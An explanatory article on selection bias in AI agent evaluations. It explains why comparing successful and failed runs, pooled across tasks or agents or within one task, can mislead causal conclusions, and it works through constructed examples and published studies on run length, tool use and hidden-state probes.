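# Selection bias when repeated AI evaluation runs are grouped by their outcome

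## What does it mean to group repeated runs by their outcome?

An AI evaluation gives a system a set of tasks and records how well it does on them. Many evaluations now test agents, which are language models connected to software that lets them run commands, edit files or browse the web. The same agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so evaluators often repeat each task several times. A common way to learn from these attempts is to group them into successes and failures, then look for differences between the groups. If the agent tested its code in most of the successful attempts and skipped testing in most of the failed ones, testing looks like the reason it succeeded.

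That inference is open to selection bias, an error that arises when the way cases are selected for a comparison depends on the things being compared. Grouping runs by outcome can introduce this bias because what the agent does during a run helps determine its outcome. The explanation an evaluator draws from comparing the two groups can still be right, but it is hard to tell when it is.

A *run* is one complete attempt by a model or agent at a task (papers also call it a rollout, trajectory or trial). Its *outcome* is the result the evaluator assigns to the finished run, usually success or failure. A *feature* is anything measured within a run, such as its length, a call to some tool, or activity in some part of the model's internals. *Outcome grouping* means sorting finished runs by outcome and comparing their features. The *success rate* is the share of runs that succeed. Evaluators compute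 it from the runs they have to estimate the share that would succeed if the system repeated the task endlessly.

### Why the same system gives different results

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and software then draws one. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, so in theory every run of the same task should be identical.

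In practice, repeated runs differ. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-Bench-Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues. They tested three models with two sets of agent software at two temperatures, and ran each combination ten times on the full benchmark. The share of issues solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of ten identical passes, and temperature 0 did not remove the spread. They attribute this to floating-point rounding, parallel computation and the way servers batch requests to the model. Temperature 0 only delayed the point at which two runs first differed, which for one model moved from a median of token 5 to token 56.

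The environment also adds variation. *EnvPilot* (2026) reports three passes of a software setup agent over the same 112 tasks at temperature 0. The agent succeeded on 84, 78 and 87 tasks, and the paper lists network delays and changing responses from outside services among the possible reasons for the differences.

Small differences between runs can grow, because each new token depends on all the earlier ones. Bjarnason and colleagues compare two temperature-0 runs on an issue from Django, a web framework. The runs matched for the first 93 tokens, then one went on to "search for the Paginator class" and the other to "check the Django source code". The first then searched a single file, put the new method in the wrong place and failed, while the second searched a whole directory and succeeded. Bjarnason and colleagues attribute the opposite outcomes to that early difference in wording. They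 may be right, but two runs are not enough to establish this, because chance still affected both runs after they diverged, and a run that starts with the narrow search might well succeed if repeated.

A *mixed-outcome task* is one on which the same system succeeds in some recorded runs and fails in others. Such tasks are common. In *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), a test of agents on aircraft emergency procedures, 268 of 876 model-task pairs (30.6%) had both successes and failures in three runs. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) reports mixed outcomes for 515 of 2,286 pairs (22.5%) in Toolathlon, a benchmark of everyday and professional software tasks, also with three runs each.

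These shares depend on how often the evaluator repeats the task. For example, if a system's true success rate on a task is 90% and its runs are independent, three runs will include both successes and failures 27% of the time, and ten runs will do so 65% of the time. A task that looks reliably solved after three runs may therefore show failures when it is run more times.

### The usual procedure

Lee's paper illustrates the full procedure. In it, 22 models each attempted 108 tasks three times, and automatic checks graded the runs. Lee kept the pairings of model and task that had mixed outcomes and split their runs into successes and failures. For each task, he listed the tools that appeared in more than half of the successful runs by other families of models, then measured how much each run's tools overlapped with that list, on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap was 0.060 higher on average for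 successful runs than for failed ones. This gap is small but well above sampling noise, and successes overlapped more than failures in about 60% of the pairings.

As a mechanism, Lee proposes that agents drift away from a task's standard route, and that each step off it makes another more likely. On that basis, he estimates that restarting the third of runs with the least overlap, three quarters of the way through, would raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%. He did not restart any runs, and he acknowledges that some unobserved property of a run could raise both its overlap and its chance of success.

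Other studies also group runs by outcome, but the runs they compare are less closely matched. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) compared successful and failed runs of three coding agents. For one agent, OpenHands, failed runs on SWE-Bench-Verified averaged 99 steps and successful runs averaged 54. The paper's counts imply about one run per agent per issue, so the successes and failures come from different issues.

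### One hundred runs of one task

In a constructed example, an agent attempts one coding task 100 times, and 60 runs succeed. The agent tests its code before submitting it in 40 of the 100 runs, and 32 of those 40 succeed.

| | Succeeded | Failed | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested before submitting | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Did not test | 28 | 32 | 60 |
| All runs | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Grouping runs by outcome means calculating percentages within each column. Of the 60 successful runs, 32 (53%) tested, compared with 8 of the 40 failed runs (20%). Calculating percentages within each row instead gives success rates, which are 80% for runs that tested (32 of 40) and 47% for runs that did not (28 of 60).

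Someone who wants to improve the agent needs a third quantity, the success rate if every run had to test, which can't be read off the table. If compulsory testing works just as voluntary testing does, the 40 runs that tested still supply 32 successes. The other 60 runs never tested, and anywhere from none to all of them could have succeeded if they had. The success rate under compulsory testing therefore lies between 32% and 92%. By the same arithmetic, the rate with testing forbidden lies between 28% and 68%. The effect of testing could be anything from a loss of 36 points to a gain of 64, a range that includes both zero and the observed 33-point gap.

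This reasoning gives every run two results, one with testing and one without, but only one can be observed. Statisticians call them potential outcomes. Greenland and Robins (2009), in *Identifiability, exchangeability and confounding revisited*, trace the formal idea to Jerzy Neyman in 1923. They note that it extends to units whose results involve chance, which have a probability of success under each condition instead of a fixed result. This extension applies to agent runs, whose results clearly involve chance.

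### Describing, predicting and explaining

*Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right* (Hernán, Hsu and Healy, 2018) divides data analysis into description, prediction and counterfactual prediction, which means predicting what would have happened if the world had been different. The 100 runs can help answer a question of each kind, but each question requires calculating a different quantity.

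| Aim | Question about the agent | Quantity it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Description | How did the successes differ from the failures? | Share of runs that tested: 53% of successes, 20% of failures |
| Prediction | This run has tested its code. How likely is it to succeed? | Success rate among runs that tested (80%), against those that did not (47%) |
| Causal explanation | Would making the agent test help? | Success rate if every run had to test, against the rate if none could: not in the table |

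Even moving from description to prediction can introduce error. Suppose an evaluator with little time reads 30 of the successes and 30 of the failures, picked at random. On average, 16 of those successes and 6 of those failures will have tested, so the shares remain 53% and 20%. But the success rate among tested runs is now 16 of 22, or 73%, because the evaluator chose equal numbers of successes and failures, which set the sample's overall success rate at one half. To recover the correct figure of 80%, the evaluator needs the true overall success rate of 60%.

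Inferring cause from prediction is harder, and more data of the same kind is not enough. Hernán and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts deaths among heart patients. A past hospital stay may be a useful predictor of death, but that doesn't mean keeping patients out of hospital would save lives. A predictive model estimates p(y | x), the probability of y among cases where x happened to occur, while evaluating an intervention requires p(y | do(x)), the probability of y when someone brings x about. *Everything Is Prediction* enthusiastically defends prediction as the basis of statistics, but concedes that even high predictive accuracy cannot establish the effect of an intervention without further assumptions. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, adds that a wrong model can sometimes predict better than the correct one, so accurate predictions are weak evidence that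 a model's explanation is right.

Advice drawn from grouped runs tends to mix description, prediction and causal claims. Majgaonkar and colleagues report from their step counts that failed runs are longer, which is a description. They suggest that stopping some runs early could save computation, which requires predicting the chance that a run will succeed once it has reached a given length. The average lengths of successful and failed runs don't provide that chance. Majgaonkar and colleagues also suggest that working in many small steps may reduce catastrophic failures, which is a causal claim about what would happen if somebody changed the agent's style.

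Shmueli uses "explanation" for causal work in general, but Hernán and colleagues find the word misleading, because a randomised trial can measure an effect while its mechanism remains unknown. Similarly, an evaluator could establish that requiring an agent to run tests raises its score by ten points without learning whether the tests catch errors or merely make the agent reread the task. A claim about the mechanism needs evidence beyond what establishes the effect.

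### Confounders and colliders

Two patterns of cause and effect account for much of the difference between the associations in the table and the causal relationships behind them. In the diagrams below, an arrow points from a cause to its effect.

A *confounder* is a common cause of the feature and the outcome:

```
tests its code  ←  finds the fault early  →  run succeeds
```

A run in which the agent finds the faulty code early has more time left for testing and is more likely to contain the right fix. Runs in which the agent tests its code will then succeed more often than the rest, even if the tests never lead to a change in the code. Greenland and Robins stress that a confounder must come before the feature. Corrections that the agent makes after a failed test come later and are part of how testing works, so an evaluator who compared only runs with the same number of these corrections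 would remove some of testing's effect.

A *collider* is a variable with two or more causes:

```
tests its code  →  run succeeds  ←  first draft is already correct
```

In this structure, the bias comes from selecting on the variable in the middle, which here is the run's outcome. Across all runs, testing and a correct first draft might be unrelated. Among successful runs, however, one that skipped testing probably had a good first draft, since otherwise it would likely have failed. Testing and a good first draft therefore look like substitutes for each other. *A structural approach to selection bias* (2004) traces a range of biases in epidemiology to this structure.

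The same selection bias occurs in a well-known medical example. Among babies of low birthweight, those whose mothers smoked during pregnancy die less often than those whose mothers did not. The usual explanation is that smoking is one cause of low birthweight and some other causes are more dangerous, so a small baby whose mother did not smoke is more likely to have one of those. Smoking does not protect babies; the difference appears because the comparison includes only small babies, and smoking affects which babies are small.

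### Two meanings of exchangeability

Statisticians and epidemiologists use "exchangeability" to mean different things. Saarela, Stephens and Moodie (2020) compare the two uses in *The role of exchangeability in causal inference*.

In the older sense, which comes from the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti, observations are exchangeable if reordering them does not change their joint probability distribution. In the example, the runs are *exchangeable* if their order carries no information, so an analyst can shuffle the 100 records as long as each run's testing and outcome stay together. De Finetti proved that an infinite exchangeable sequence behaves like independent draws from one fixed but unknown distribution. This result justifies using 80% as a forecast for the next run that tests. The justification no longer holds if, for example, the provider replaces the model after run 50.

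Epidemiologists apply the word to groups. Greenland and Robins call two groups exchangeable, or comparable, if their outcomes would be the same whenever both underwent the same exposure. In the example, two groups of runs are *comparable* if they would have had the same success rate had testing been set the same way in both. Groups can also be only partly comparable. They might do equally well with testing forbidden but differ with testing compulsory, if one contained more of the errors that tests can catch.

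Runs can be exchangeable even when the groups are not comparable. Shuffling the 100 records changes no number in the table, and the runs that found the fault early stay in the row that tested. Saarela and colleagues say that exchangeability within each group is enough to predict the outcome of a further member of that group, but a causal claim also requires judging that the groups are exchangeable with each other. Here, that means judging that the 60 runs that skipped testing would also have succeeded 80% of the time if they had tested, giving 48 successes instead of 28. The success rate under compulsory testing would then be 80% as well. We cannot confirm that judgement from the table, because none of those 60 runs tested.

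## Why does pooling runs from different tasks mislead?

The successes and failures in the example above all came from 100 runs of one task. Benchmarks contain hundreds of tasks, and evaluators often pool the runs from all of them, putting every success in one group and every failure in the other. Most of the successes then come from tasks that are easy for the agent and most of the failures from tasks that are hard for it, so a difference between the groups may only reflect a difference between the tasks.

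Successful and failed runs can come from almost separate sets of tasks. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, ran one coding agent eight times on each of 150 tasks from SWE-Bench-Verified. The agent succeeded in 68% of runs, but it solved 77 tasks every time and never solved 28. By these counts, about three quarters of its successes came from tasks it never failed, and nearly 60% of its failures came from tasks it never solved. Never-solved tasks were more common for a weaker agent, a small coding model in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), which failed all eight of its runs on 83 of 128 tasks.

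### How pooling can reverse a result

In a constructed example, an agent attempts an easy task and a hard task ten times each.

| | Successful runs | Their average steps | Failed runs | Their average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task | 9 | 12 | 1 | 10 |
| Hard task | 1 | 32 | 9 | 30 |
| Both tasks pooled | 10 | 14 | 10 | 28 |

On each task, successful runs are two steps longer than failed ones, but in the pooled data they are half as long. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, or Simpson's reversal, after Edward Simpson, who described it in 1951. It happens here because nine of the ten successes come from the easy task, where every run is short, and nine of the ten failures come from the hard task, where every run is long.

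The pooled gap is the sum of a gap within tasks and a gap due to the mix of tasks:

```
pooled gap = Σ s(t) × [a(t) − b(t)]  +  Σ [s(t) − f(t)] × b(t)
```

Here s(t) and f(t) are the shares of all successes and all failures that come from task t, and a(t) and b(t) are the average step counts of successful and failed runs on that task. The left-hand sum is the gap within tasks, which is 2 steps. The right-hand sum is (0.9 − 0.1) × 10 + (0.1 − 0.9) × 30, or −16 steps, and together they give the pooled gap of −14. More runs would make the averages more precise, but the −16 would remain even if the agent attempted each task 1,000 times.

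Task difficulty is a confounder in this example because it affects both the length of a run and its chance of success. It can also distort comparisons of other features. In *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations* (2026), an apparent 19% gain from retrieval came from comparing familiar incidents with novel ones.

### Nineteen coding agents on the same tasks

Run length is a good test case because several studies have measured it. Majgaonkar and colleagues studied three agents on two versions of SWE-bench and found that failed runs averaged 12.6% to 82.5% more steps than successful ones. They did not adjust for task difficulty.

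Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, asked whether this gap remains after such an adjustment. They downloaded 9,374 runs from the public SWE-Bench-Verified leaderboard, produced by 19 agents that combined 8 agent frameworks with 14 language models. Nearly every agent had attempted all 500 tasks once, so an analyst can compare one agent's runs across tasks or different agents' runs on one task.

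Comparing across tasks, Mehtiyev and Assunção found that all 19 agents took 14.0% to 111.9% more steps when they failed. This agrees with the earlier study, but the two results are not fully independent, because both studies probably analysed the same leaderboard submissions for OpenHands and SWE-agent. The numbers of tasks these agents solved match exactly (265 and 333 of 500), and the length gaps almost match.

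Mehtiyev and Assunção also found that every agent took more steps on tasks that fewer agents solved, which is the link that confounding requires. The rank correlations between length and solve rate ranged from −0.13 to −0.57. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) found the same pattern outside software repair. Failed runs were longer than successful ones, and task families with lower pass rates also had longer runs.

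Mehtiyev and Assunção then compared different agents on the same task. This comparison needs both successes and failures, so they excluded 55 tasks that no agent solved and 29 that every agent solved. On the remaining 416 contested tasks, the result reversed. Successful runs averaged 44.0 steps and failed runs 39.6, and successful runs were longer on 263 of the 416 tasks (63%), far more often than expected by chance.

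The greater length of successful runs doesn't show that taking more steps helps. The agents in the study solved between 15.1% and 79.2% of the tasks, so on a contested task the successes come mostly from strong agents and the failures mostly from weak ones. If strong agents tend to take more steps whether or not they succeed, that alone will make successful runs longer.

In a second constructed example, ten strong agents and ten weak agents each attempt one task once. Eight strong agents succeed in an average of 58 steps, and the other two fail in an average of 60. Two weak agents succeed in an average of 28 steps, and the other eight fail in an average of 30. When the runs are pooled, successes average 52 steps and failures 36, even though successes are shorter than failures within each group.

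Mehtiyev and Assunção recognise this problem and conclude that length reflects both the task's difficulty and the agent's capability. Each agent attempted each task only once, so we can't learn from either of their comparisons whether an agent that repeats a task is more likely to succeed when its run is longer.

They suggest looking at how agents spend their steps instead. Agents that waited longer before their first edit solved more tasks (a correlation of 0.68 across the 19 agents), as did agents that spent more of their steps checking their work (0.50). But each agent is one data point in these correlations, so they too are comparisons across agents. The language model is an obvious confounder. Changing the model inside the SWE-agent framework changed the success rate by up to 51.5 percentage points, and a better model may both read more before editing and write better fixes. One agent,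 however, solved 78% of tasks while spending almost no steps on checking. Mehtiyev and Assunção propose monitoring runs for early edits, but their data do not show whether early edits predict failure among runs of the same agent.

### Repeated runs of one agent on one task

In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran each of eight models four times on every SWE-Bench-Verified task, using the OpenHands framework. They measured token use, which tends to grow with the number of steps because the agent rereads its whole history at each step.

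Bai and colleagues found the familiar pattern that tasks using more tokens had lower success rates. They then ranked each model's four runs on each task from fewest tokens to most. The success rate rose modestly from the first run in this ranking to the second and then levelled off, so runs that used more tokens did no worse on average than the run that used the fewest. The strong association across tasks is therefore weak evidence about whether stopping a run that has used many tokens would avoid a wasted attempt.

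Bai and colleagues compared runs of the same agent on the same task, as Lee did for tool use. This removes differences between tasks and between agents, leaving only what varies between runs.

### Predicting correct answers from hidden states

The same confusion arises when the feature is internal to the model. Researchers train small classifiers, called *probes*, to predict whether an answer will be correct from the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes while processing text. They often evaluate probes by AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

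A high AUROC may mean only that the probe detects easy questions. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) gives an example with two questions and ten answers to each, in which the AUROC is 0.9 for all twenty answers together but 0.5 within each question. The easy and hard tasks above produce the same figures if a score is high for every run of the easy task and low for every run of the hard one. Within each task all runs tie, so the AUROC is 0.5. Across both tasks, there are 100 ways to pair a success with a failure. In 81 of them, the success is from the easy task and the failure is from the hard one, so the success has the higher score. Another 18 pairs come from the same task and tie, which counts as half right. In the last pair, the failure has the higher score. The total is 90 out of 100, which is an AUROC of 0.9.

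Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, tested a probe both across and within questions. The model, Ouro-RLTT, is "looped" because it passes each token through the same layers four times. The probe read only the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning on synthetic logic questions, using answers that had not yet stated a conclusion. On an initial set of questions, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities the model assigned to its own tokens.

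Kirin then generated 1,164 harder questions and added six simple facts about each question to the comparison, including its length and the number of steps in its proof.

| Information used to predict correctness | AUROC across questions |
|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.530 |
| Token probabilities and facts about the question | 0.681 |
| Hidden states | 0.683 |
| All of these | 0.734 |

Simple facts about the question, combined with the token probabilities, predicted correctness about as well as the hidden states did. Adding the hidden states raised the AUROC by 0.053, but the 95% interval ran from −0.006 to 0.109, so the true gain could be zero. Much of what the probe predicts across questions can therefore be predicted from the question. Kirin does not estimate how much of the probe's information is about difficulty, and we can't work it out from the table, since two predictors can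 score equally well using different information.

A signal remained when Kirin compared answers to the same question. In 73 held-out pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, the probe scored the correct answer higher 74% of the time, with an interval of 64% to 83%. Token probabilities and facts about the question reached 52%, close to guessing, as one would expect when those facts are identical for both answers.

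The remaining signal may have a fairly ordinary explanation. In most pairs, the incorrect answer was also the one the model stated sooner, and the probe did well only on those pairs. A simple classifier based on the words in the same 48 tokens did equally well, so the hidden states may add little to what the text already shows. The result also didn't clearly carry over to other settings. The probe ranked 53% of pairs correctly on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 57% on another version of the model, and both intervals included 50%.

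In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), a probe's AUROC within questions was above chance but below its overall AUROC on every dataset, which suggests that the overall score came mainly from differences between questions.

### Comparing within tasks and choosing weights

The basic remedy is to calculate the difference between successful and failed runs within each task, then average those differences across tasks. In the first constructed example, this gives the correct result that successful runs take two more steps than failed runs.

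Adjusting for rated difficulty is a weaker substitute, because ratings miss much of what makes a task hard for an agent. SWE-Bench-Verified includes human estimates of how long each fix should take. Bai and colleagues found that these estimates correlated only weakly with token use (rank correlation 0.32). Mehtiyev and Assunção found 12 tasks that none of their 19 agents solved, even though each required changing at most ten lines in a single file and annotators had expected it to take under an hour. An analyst who matched runs on patch size or estimated time would count these 12 among the easier tasks.

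The average also needs stated weights, because the size of the gap may vary between tasks. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* gives equal weight to every question with both outcomes. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) groups questions of equal difficulty and weights each group by its number of correct–incorrect pairs. Its new confidence estimate beat the confidence stated in models' outputs by 0.08 AUROC before controlling for difficulty and by 0.05 after.

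The choice of weights can reverse a result. Suppose, in another constructed example, that one task has 5 successes in 10 runs, with successes 3 steps shorter than failures, and another has 9 successes in 10, with successes 5 steps longer. If the tasks are weighted equally, successes are 1 step longer on average. If they are weighted by their number of success–failure pairs, 25 and 9, successes are 0.9 steps shorter on average. Equal weights describe the average task, while pair weights give more weight to tasks with a more even split between success and failure. An evaluator who cares about performance in use might prefer to weight tasks by how often users request them.

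However the tasks are weighted, only those with both successes and failures can contribute to a within-task comparison. Bjarnason and colleagues report the share of tasks an agent would solve at least once in five attempts and the share it would solve all five times. The difference is the share with mixed outcomes, which was 37% for one of their agents and 27% for another, so a within-task comparison using five runs would discard most of the benchmark. Shen and colleagues used a stricter filter, studying failures only from tasks with two to six successes in eight runs, which left 21 of their 150 tasks.

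More runs would produce more mixed-outcome tasks, but a task that enters the comparison through one rare success has only one successful run to compare with its failures, so its estimated gap is very noisy. A task the agent can never solve has no successes to compare, however many times it runs. Lessons from mixed-outcome tasks may not apply to such tasks. For example, more careful testing might help an agent that sometimes finds the right fix but not one that never understands the problem. Even on mixed-outcome tasks, comparing runs of the same task does not remove confounders that vary between runs, such as whether the agent happened to find the fault early.

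## Can runs of the same task show what caused success?

Comparing repeated runs of one agent on one task avoids confounding by task and by agent, and every run starts from the same instructions and files. If one run succeeds and another fails, the difference must come from what happened during the runs, and only chance made them diverge. Medical researchers randomize patients so that chance decides who receives a treatment, and here the sampling software seems to provide the same kind of randomization without extra effort.

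In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) argue that when some runs of a task succeed and others fail, "the outcome is decided along the path itself". They ran each model 50 times on each task. Simple classifiers trained on some of a task's runs predicted the outcomes of its other runs with an AUROC of up to 0.95. Because the classifiers were given whole runs, including the last actions, their accuracy shows that successful and failed runs differ by the time they end, but it doesn't show which difference caused the outcome.

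Some developers keep conditions the same across the runs they compare. *Hippo* (2026), a method for agents that learn from their own attempts, runs several attempts in parallel with a fixed model and the same stored memory. Each attempt has its own copy of the environment, so no attempt can affect another.

Other systems use a language model to compare the runs. *Unified Context Evolution for LLM Agents* (2026) instructs the model to find the earliest decision at which a successful and a failed run diverged, then give a general rule that explains the difference. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) asks for "one concise causal statement" but also allows the model to answer that there is no systematic difference. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) turns the comparison into instructions about what to do and what to avoid next time. A rule found this way may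 well help. Developers can test that by giving the rule to the agent, but it is harder to tell from the recorded runs alone.

### The canonical-path study

Lee gives the fullest argument that they can. His comparison of tool use covered 515 mixed-outcome pairings of a model and a task, 267 with one success in three runs and 248 with two. He calls the tools that appear in more than half of a task's successful runs its *canonical path*, although it is an unordered set of tool names. He then scores each run by its Jaccard similarity to that set:

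```
overlap = (tools in both the run and the path) / (tools in either)
```

In one task, creating a milestone on the code-hosting site GitHub, the path has three tools, one each for fetching structured data, writing a file and declaring the task done. A run that used exactly these tools would score 1. A run that used only the data-fetching tool and a tool for fetching web pages would score 0.25, because the run and the path would share one of the four tools they include between them. The score therefore falls when a run misses a usual tool or adds an unusual one.

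This measure could be circular, because the path comes from successful runs. A successful run that used an unusual tool helps put that tool on the list Lee then scores the run against, while failed runs don't affect the list. He therefore recalculated the path without any runs by the model he was scoring, and again without runs by any model in its family, meaning models from the same organisation or built on the same base model.

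| How Lee measured overlap | Average gap between successes and failures |
|---|---|
| Path from all successful runs | 0.082 |
| Path excludes the model's own runs | 0.067 |
| Path excludes the model's family | 0.060 |
| Only tools whose names don't refer to the task's domain | 0.036 |
| Adjusted for run length | 0.053 |
| Most influential task removed | 0.050 |

Excluding the model's own runs removed about 18% of the original gap, so circularity explains only a small part of it. The remaining gap is 0.060, with a 95% interval of 0.043 to 0.077. It is based on 488 pairings, because the other 27 had too few successes from other families to define a path. The gap hardly changed when Lee raised or lowered the threshold of one half. Successful runs therefore use the usual tools more than failed runs of the same model on the same task. In Lee's regression, an extra 0.060 of overlap is associated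 with a success rate 5.3 percentage points higher.

To read this as an effect, Lee assumes that "run-level stochasticity is exogenous to potential outcomes", meaning that the random seed behind a run's sampling is unrelated to the results the run could have had. This is plausible if the runs start alike. However, *The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the benchmark Lee used, describes tasks that draw on live services and real-time information such as train schedules, so two runs at different times may face slightly different tasks. Even if every run started identically, the assumption would cover only the seed, and Lee's conclusion is about overlap with the path.

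Lee ran no intervention to test whether overlap causes success. He calculated the 8.8-point gain from restarting low-overlap runs by supposing that each restarted run reaches the overlap of successful runs on the same task, then using his regression to predict its chance of success. This calculation assumes that overlap causes success. But a restarted run is also another attempt by the same agent. Across the 515 pairings, 763 of 1,545 runs succeeded (49%), so a fresh attempt alone might raise the success rate from 44.9% to about 49%, roughly half the gain that Lee estimates.

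### What a random seed randomises

The seed affects every random draw in a run, so two runs with different seeds may differ in which file the agent opens first, how it interprets an error, what fix it writes and whether it tests that fix. Chance assigns these features together, so a difference in success can be attributed only to the whole set of them. Similarly, if a fair lottery sends patients to one of two hospitals with different surgeons and different food, researchers can use the lottery to measure the effect of going to one hospital instead of the other, but not the effect of the food.

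The constructed table of 100 runs shows how this can mislead. The agent succeeded in 80% of the runs where it tested and 47% of the runs where it didn't. Suppose the evaluator also recorded whether the agent found the right file early.

| | Runs | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the file early, tested | 30 | 30 | 100% |
| Found the file early, did not test | 20 | 20 | 100% |
| Did not find it early, tested | 10 | 2 | 20% |
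| Did not find it early, did not test | 40 | 8 | 20% |

Testing makes no difference in either half. It is correlated with success in the original table because 30 of the 40 runs that tested had found the file early, compared with 20 of the 60 that did not test. If every run had to test and these rates held, all 50 early finders and 10 of the others would succeed, giving the same total of 60 successes as before.

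All 100 runs come from one agent on one task, and which of them found the file early was due only to chance. This chance difference is still a confounder, because it affected both testing and success. The second table shows whether testing caused success only if nothing else affected both. An evaluator would still need to ask what else differed between the 10 late runs that tested and the 40 that did not.

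Something similar may explain Lee's result. An agent that runs into difficulty tries tools other than the usual ones, so the difficulty lowers both its overlap and its chance of success. On the GitHub task, one run by the model GLM-4.6 succeeded in six steps. A failed run called the same tools for five steps, then fetched a web page, made 32 more calls to tools outside the path, and never wrote the file. Lee sees this fetch as the point where the run began to drift from the path. But the agent may have fetched the page because something had already gone wrong, such as a mistyped address in an earlier call, which a comparison of tool names would miss.

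Two of the three tools on that path also tend to appear only when a run is nearly finished. One writes data to a file, which an agent can't do if it never obtains the data. The other, the last on the path, declares the task complete. As Li and colleagues explain, calling it ends the run immediately, and a run that uses up its limit of 100 turns never calls it. An agent can also finish without it by replying in plain text, and some failed runs do call it. One of these analysed a single year of 1940s music charts, suggested repeating the same steps for the other years and then ended the task. Still, to the extent that failed runs end without calling this last tool, overlap measures a run's outcome as well as its route. Lee's check on generic tools probably doesn't remove this problem, because the tool's name refers to no particular domain.

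Lee's evidence that drift causes more drift is ambiguous in the same way. After a call to a tool outside the path, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be outside it too. Each detour may make another more likely, or a struggling agent may make several unusual calls in a row. Detours are also common in successful runs. *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026), a study of agents that operate graphical interfaces, found at least one deviation from the expected path or one loop of repeated actions in 51% of 1,294 successful runs.

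### When the next action is as good as randomised

Chance isolates one part of a run if the comparison is narrow enough. A run's *prefix*, h, is everything that has happened in it up to a given step. The agent's next action depends on h and on fresh sampling noise, u. The result depends on h, that action and all later randomness, v, which includes the agent's later draws and the environment's behaviour.

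```
next action:  A = choose(h, u)
result:       Y = finish(h, A, v)
```

Take only the runs with prefix h. Among these, the sole reason that some took action a and others took action b is that they drew different values of u. If u is independent of v, the runs that took a face the same distribution of later luck as the runs that took b. The success rate observed after an action is then also the rate that would follow if somebody imposed the action:

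```
P(success | h, A = a)  =  P(success | h, do(A = a))
```

Comparing actions after a shared prefix is therefore a causal comparison. It works like a trial in which a doctor decides each patient's treatment by tossing a coin weighted by the patient's medical history. Patients with different histories have different chances of treatment, but among those with the same history, only the coin determines who is treated. Facts the agent can't see, such as where the fault lies, don't bias the comparison, because they can influence the agent's choice only through the prefix. The comparison does require that both actions have some chance of occurring, and that the randomness in the agent's choice is independent of anything else that affects the result. It fails if an outside condition such as server load affects both the choice and the result.

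Strictly, chance picks the next token. A language model gives each candidate token i a score w(i) based on the preceding text, and *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) gives the standard formula that turns these scores into probabilities at temperature T:

```
P(i) = exp(w(i)/T) / Σ exp(w(j)/T)
```

A token is rarely a whole action. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) gives the example of "move left" and "move right", which begin with the same token. Agents also often write out some reasoning before they act, so the draws that produce an action also produce its reasoning. Suppose an agent guesses correctly where the fault is and then opens that file. If the guess stays in its context, it may help with every later step. Runs that open this file first will do better partly because they contain the guess, and forcing an agent to open the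 same file without it might help less. Comparing runs by which file they open first therefore measures the effect of the whole step, including its reasoning. To isolate the effect of the action, an analyst needs to compare runs that also share the reasoning.

All runs of a task share the same prefix before the first step, so an analyst can compare all of them by their first step. In another constructed example, 50 of 100 runs start by searching the code and 35 of these succeed, while the other 50 start by reading the documentation and 25 succeed. The 20-point difference estimates the effect of starting with a search instead of the documentation, including later effects such as finding the right file sooner. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval of about 1 to 39 points.

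Runs of the same task don't share a prefix for long. Bjarnason and colleagues found that even at temperature 0, runs of one model typically diverged by token 56, so within a few steps hardly any two runs match exactly. An analyst can group similar prefixes, but must then judge again whether there are confounders, meaning remaining differences that affect both the next action and the result. An experimenter can instead save one prefix and start many new runs from it, to estimate the chance of success from that point or to try different next actions.

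In the 100-run example, the agent decides late in the run whether to test, and by then every run has a different prefix. Run length and tool set are even harder to interpret, because no single random draw determines them. They build up over many steps, as the agent responds to how the run is going, until it finishes or gives up. Comparing runs by length or tool set shows a causal effect only if we also assume that nothing during the run influenced both that feature and the result.

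Even a well-defined feature may have no single effect, because its effect can depend on what else the agent changed. In *Accelerate Bench*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) asked agents to speed up scientific programs and scored each run by the share of running time it saved. Among runs of the same model on the same task, those that used parallel or vectorised computation scored 8.9 points higher on average, with an interval of 1.9 to 17.0. But to measure the effects of particular changes, they reran submitted programs with those changes switched on or off. In one program, delaying the loading of certain libraries made it only 1.01 times faster by itself. When another change let the program often avoid using those libraries, the same delay made it about 6.4 times faster. Grouping runs by whether they contain the delay would average its effect over whichever combinations of changes the agents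 happened to submit.

### What the first tool call shows

Lee has data on the first tool choice, the one point at which all of a task's runs share a prefix. In 222 of his mixed-outcome pairings, the three runs did not all open with the same tool. Of the 308 runs that opened with a tool other than the most common one, 51.3% succeeded (interval 45.6% to 57.0%), which is compatible with the 50% he would expect if the choice made no difference. He takes this as evidence that early sampling does not predict the outcome, and therefore as support for his identifying assumption.

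But fresh noise randomises the first action whether or not that action affects the result. If only 30% of these runs had succeeded, the natural conclusion would have been that the opening matters, but the seed would have been just as random. The test therefore estimates the effect of an unusual opening and can't check the assumption.

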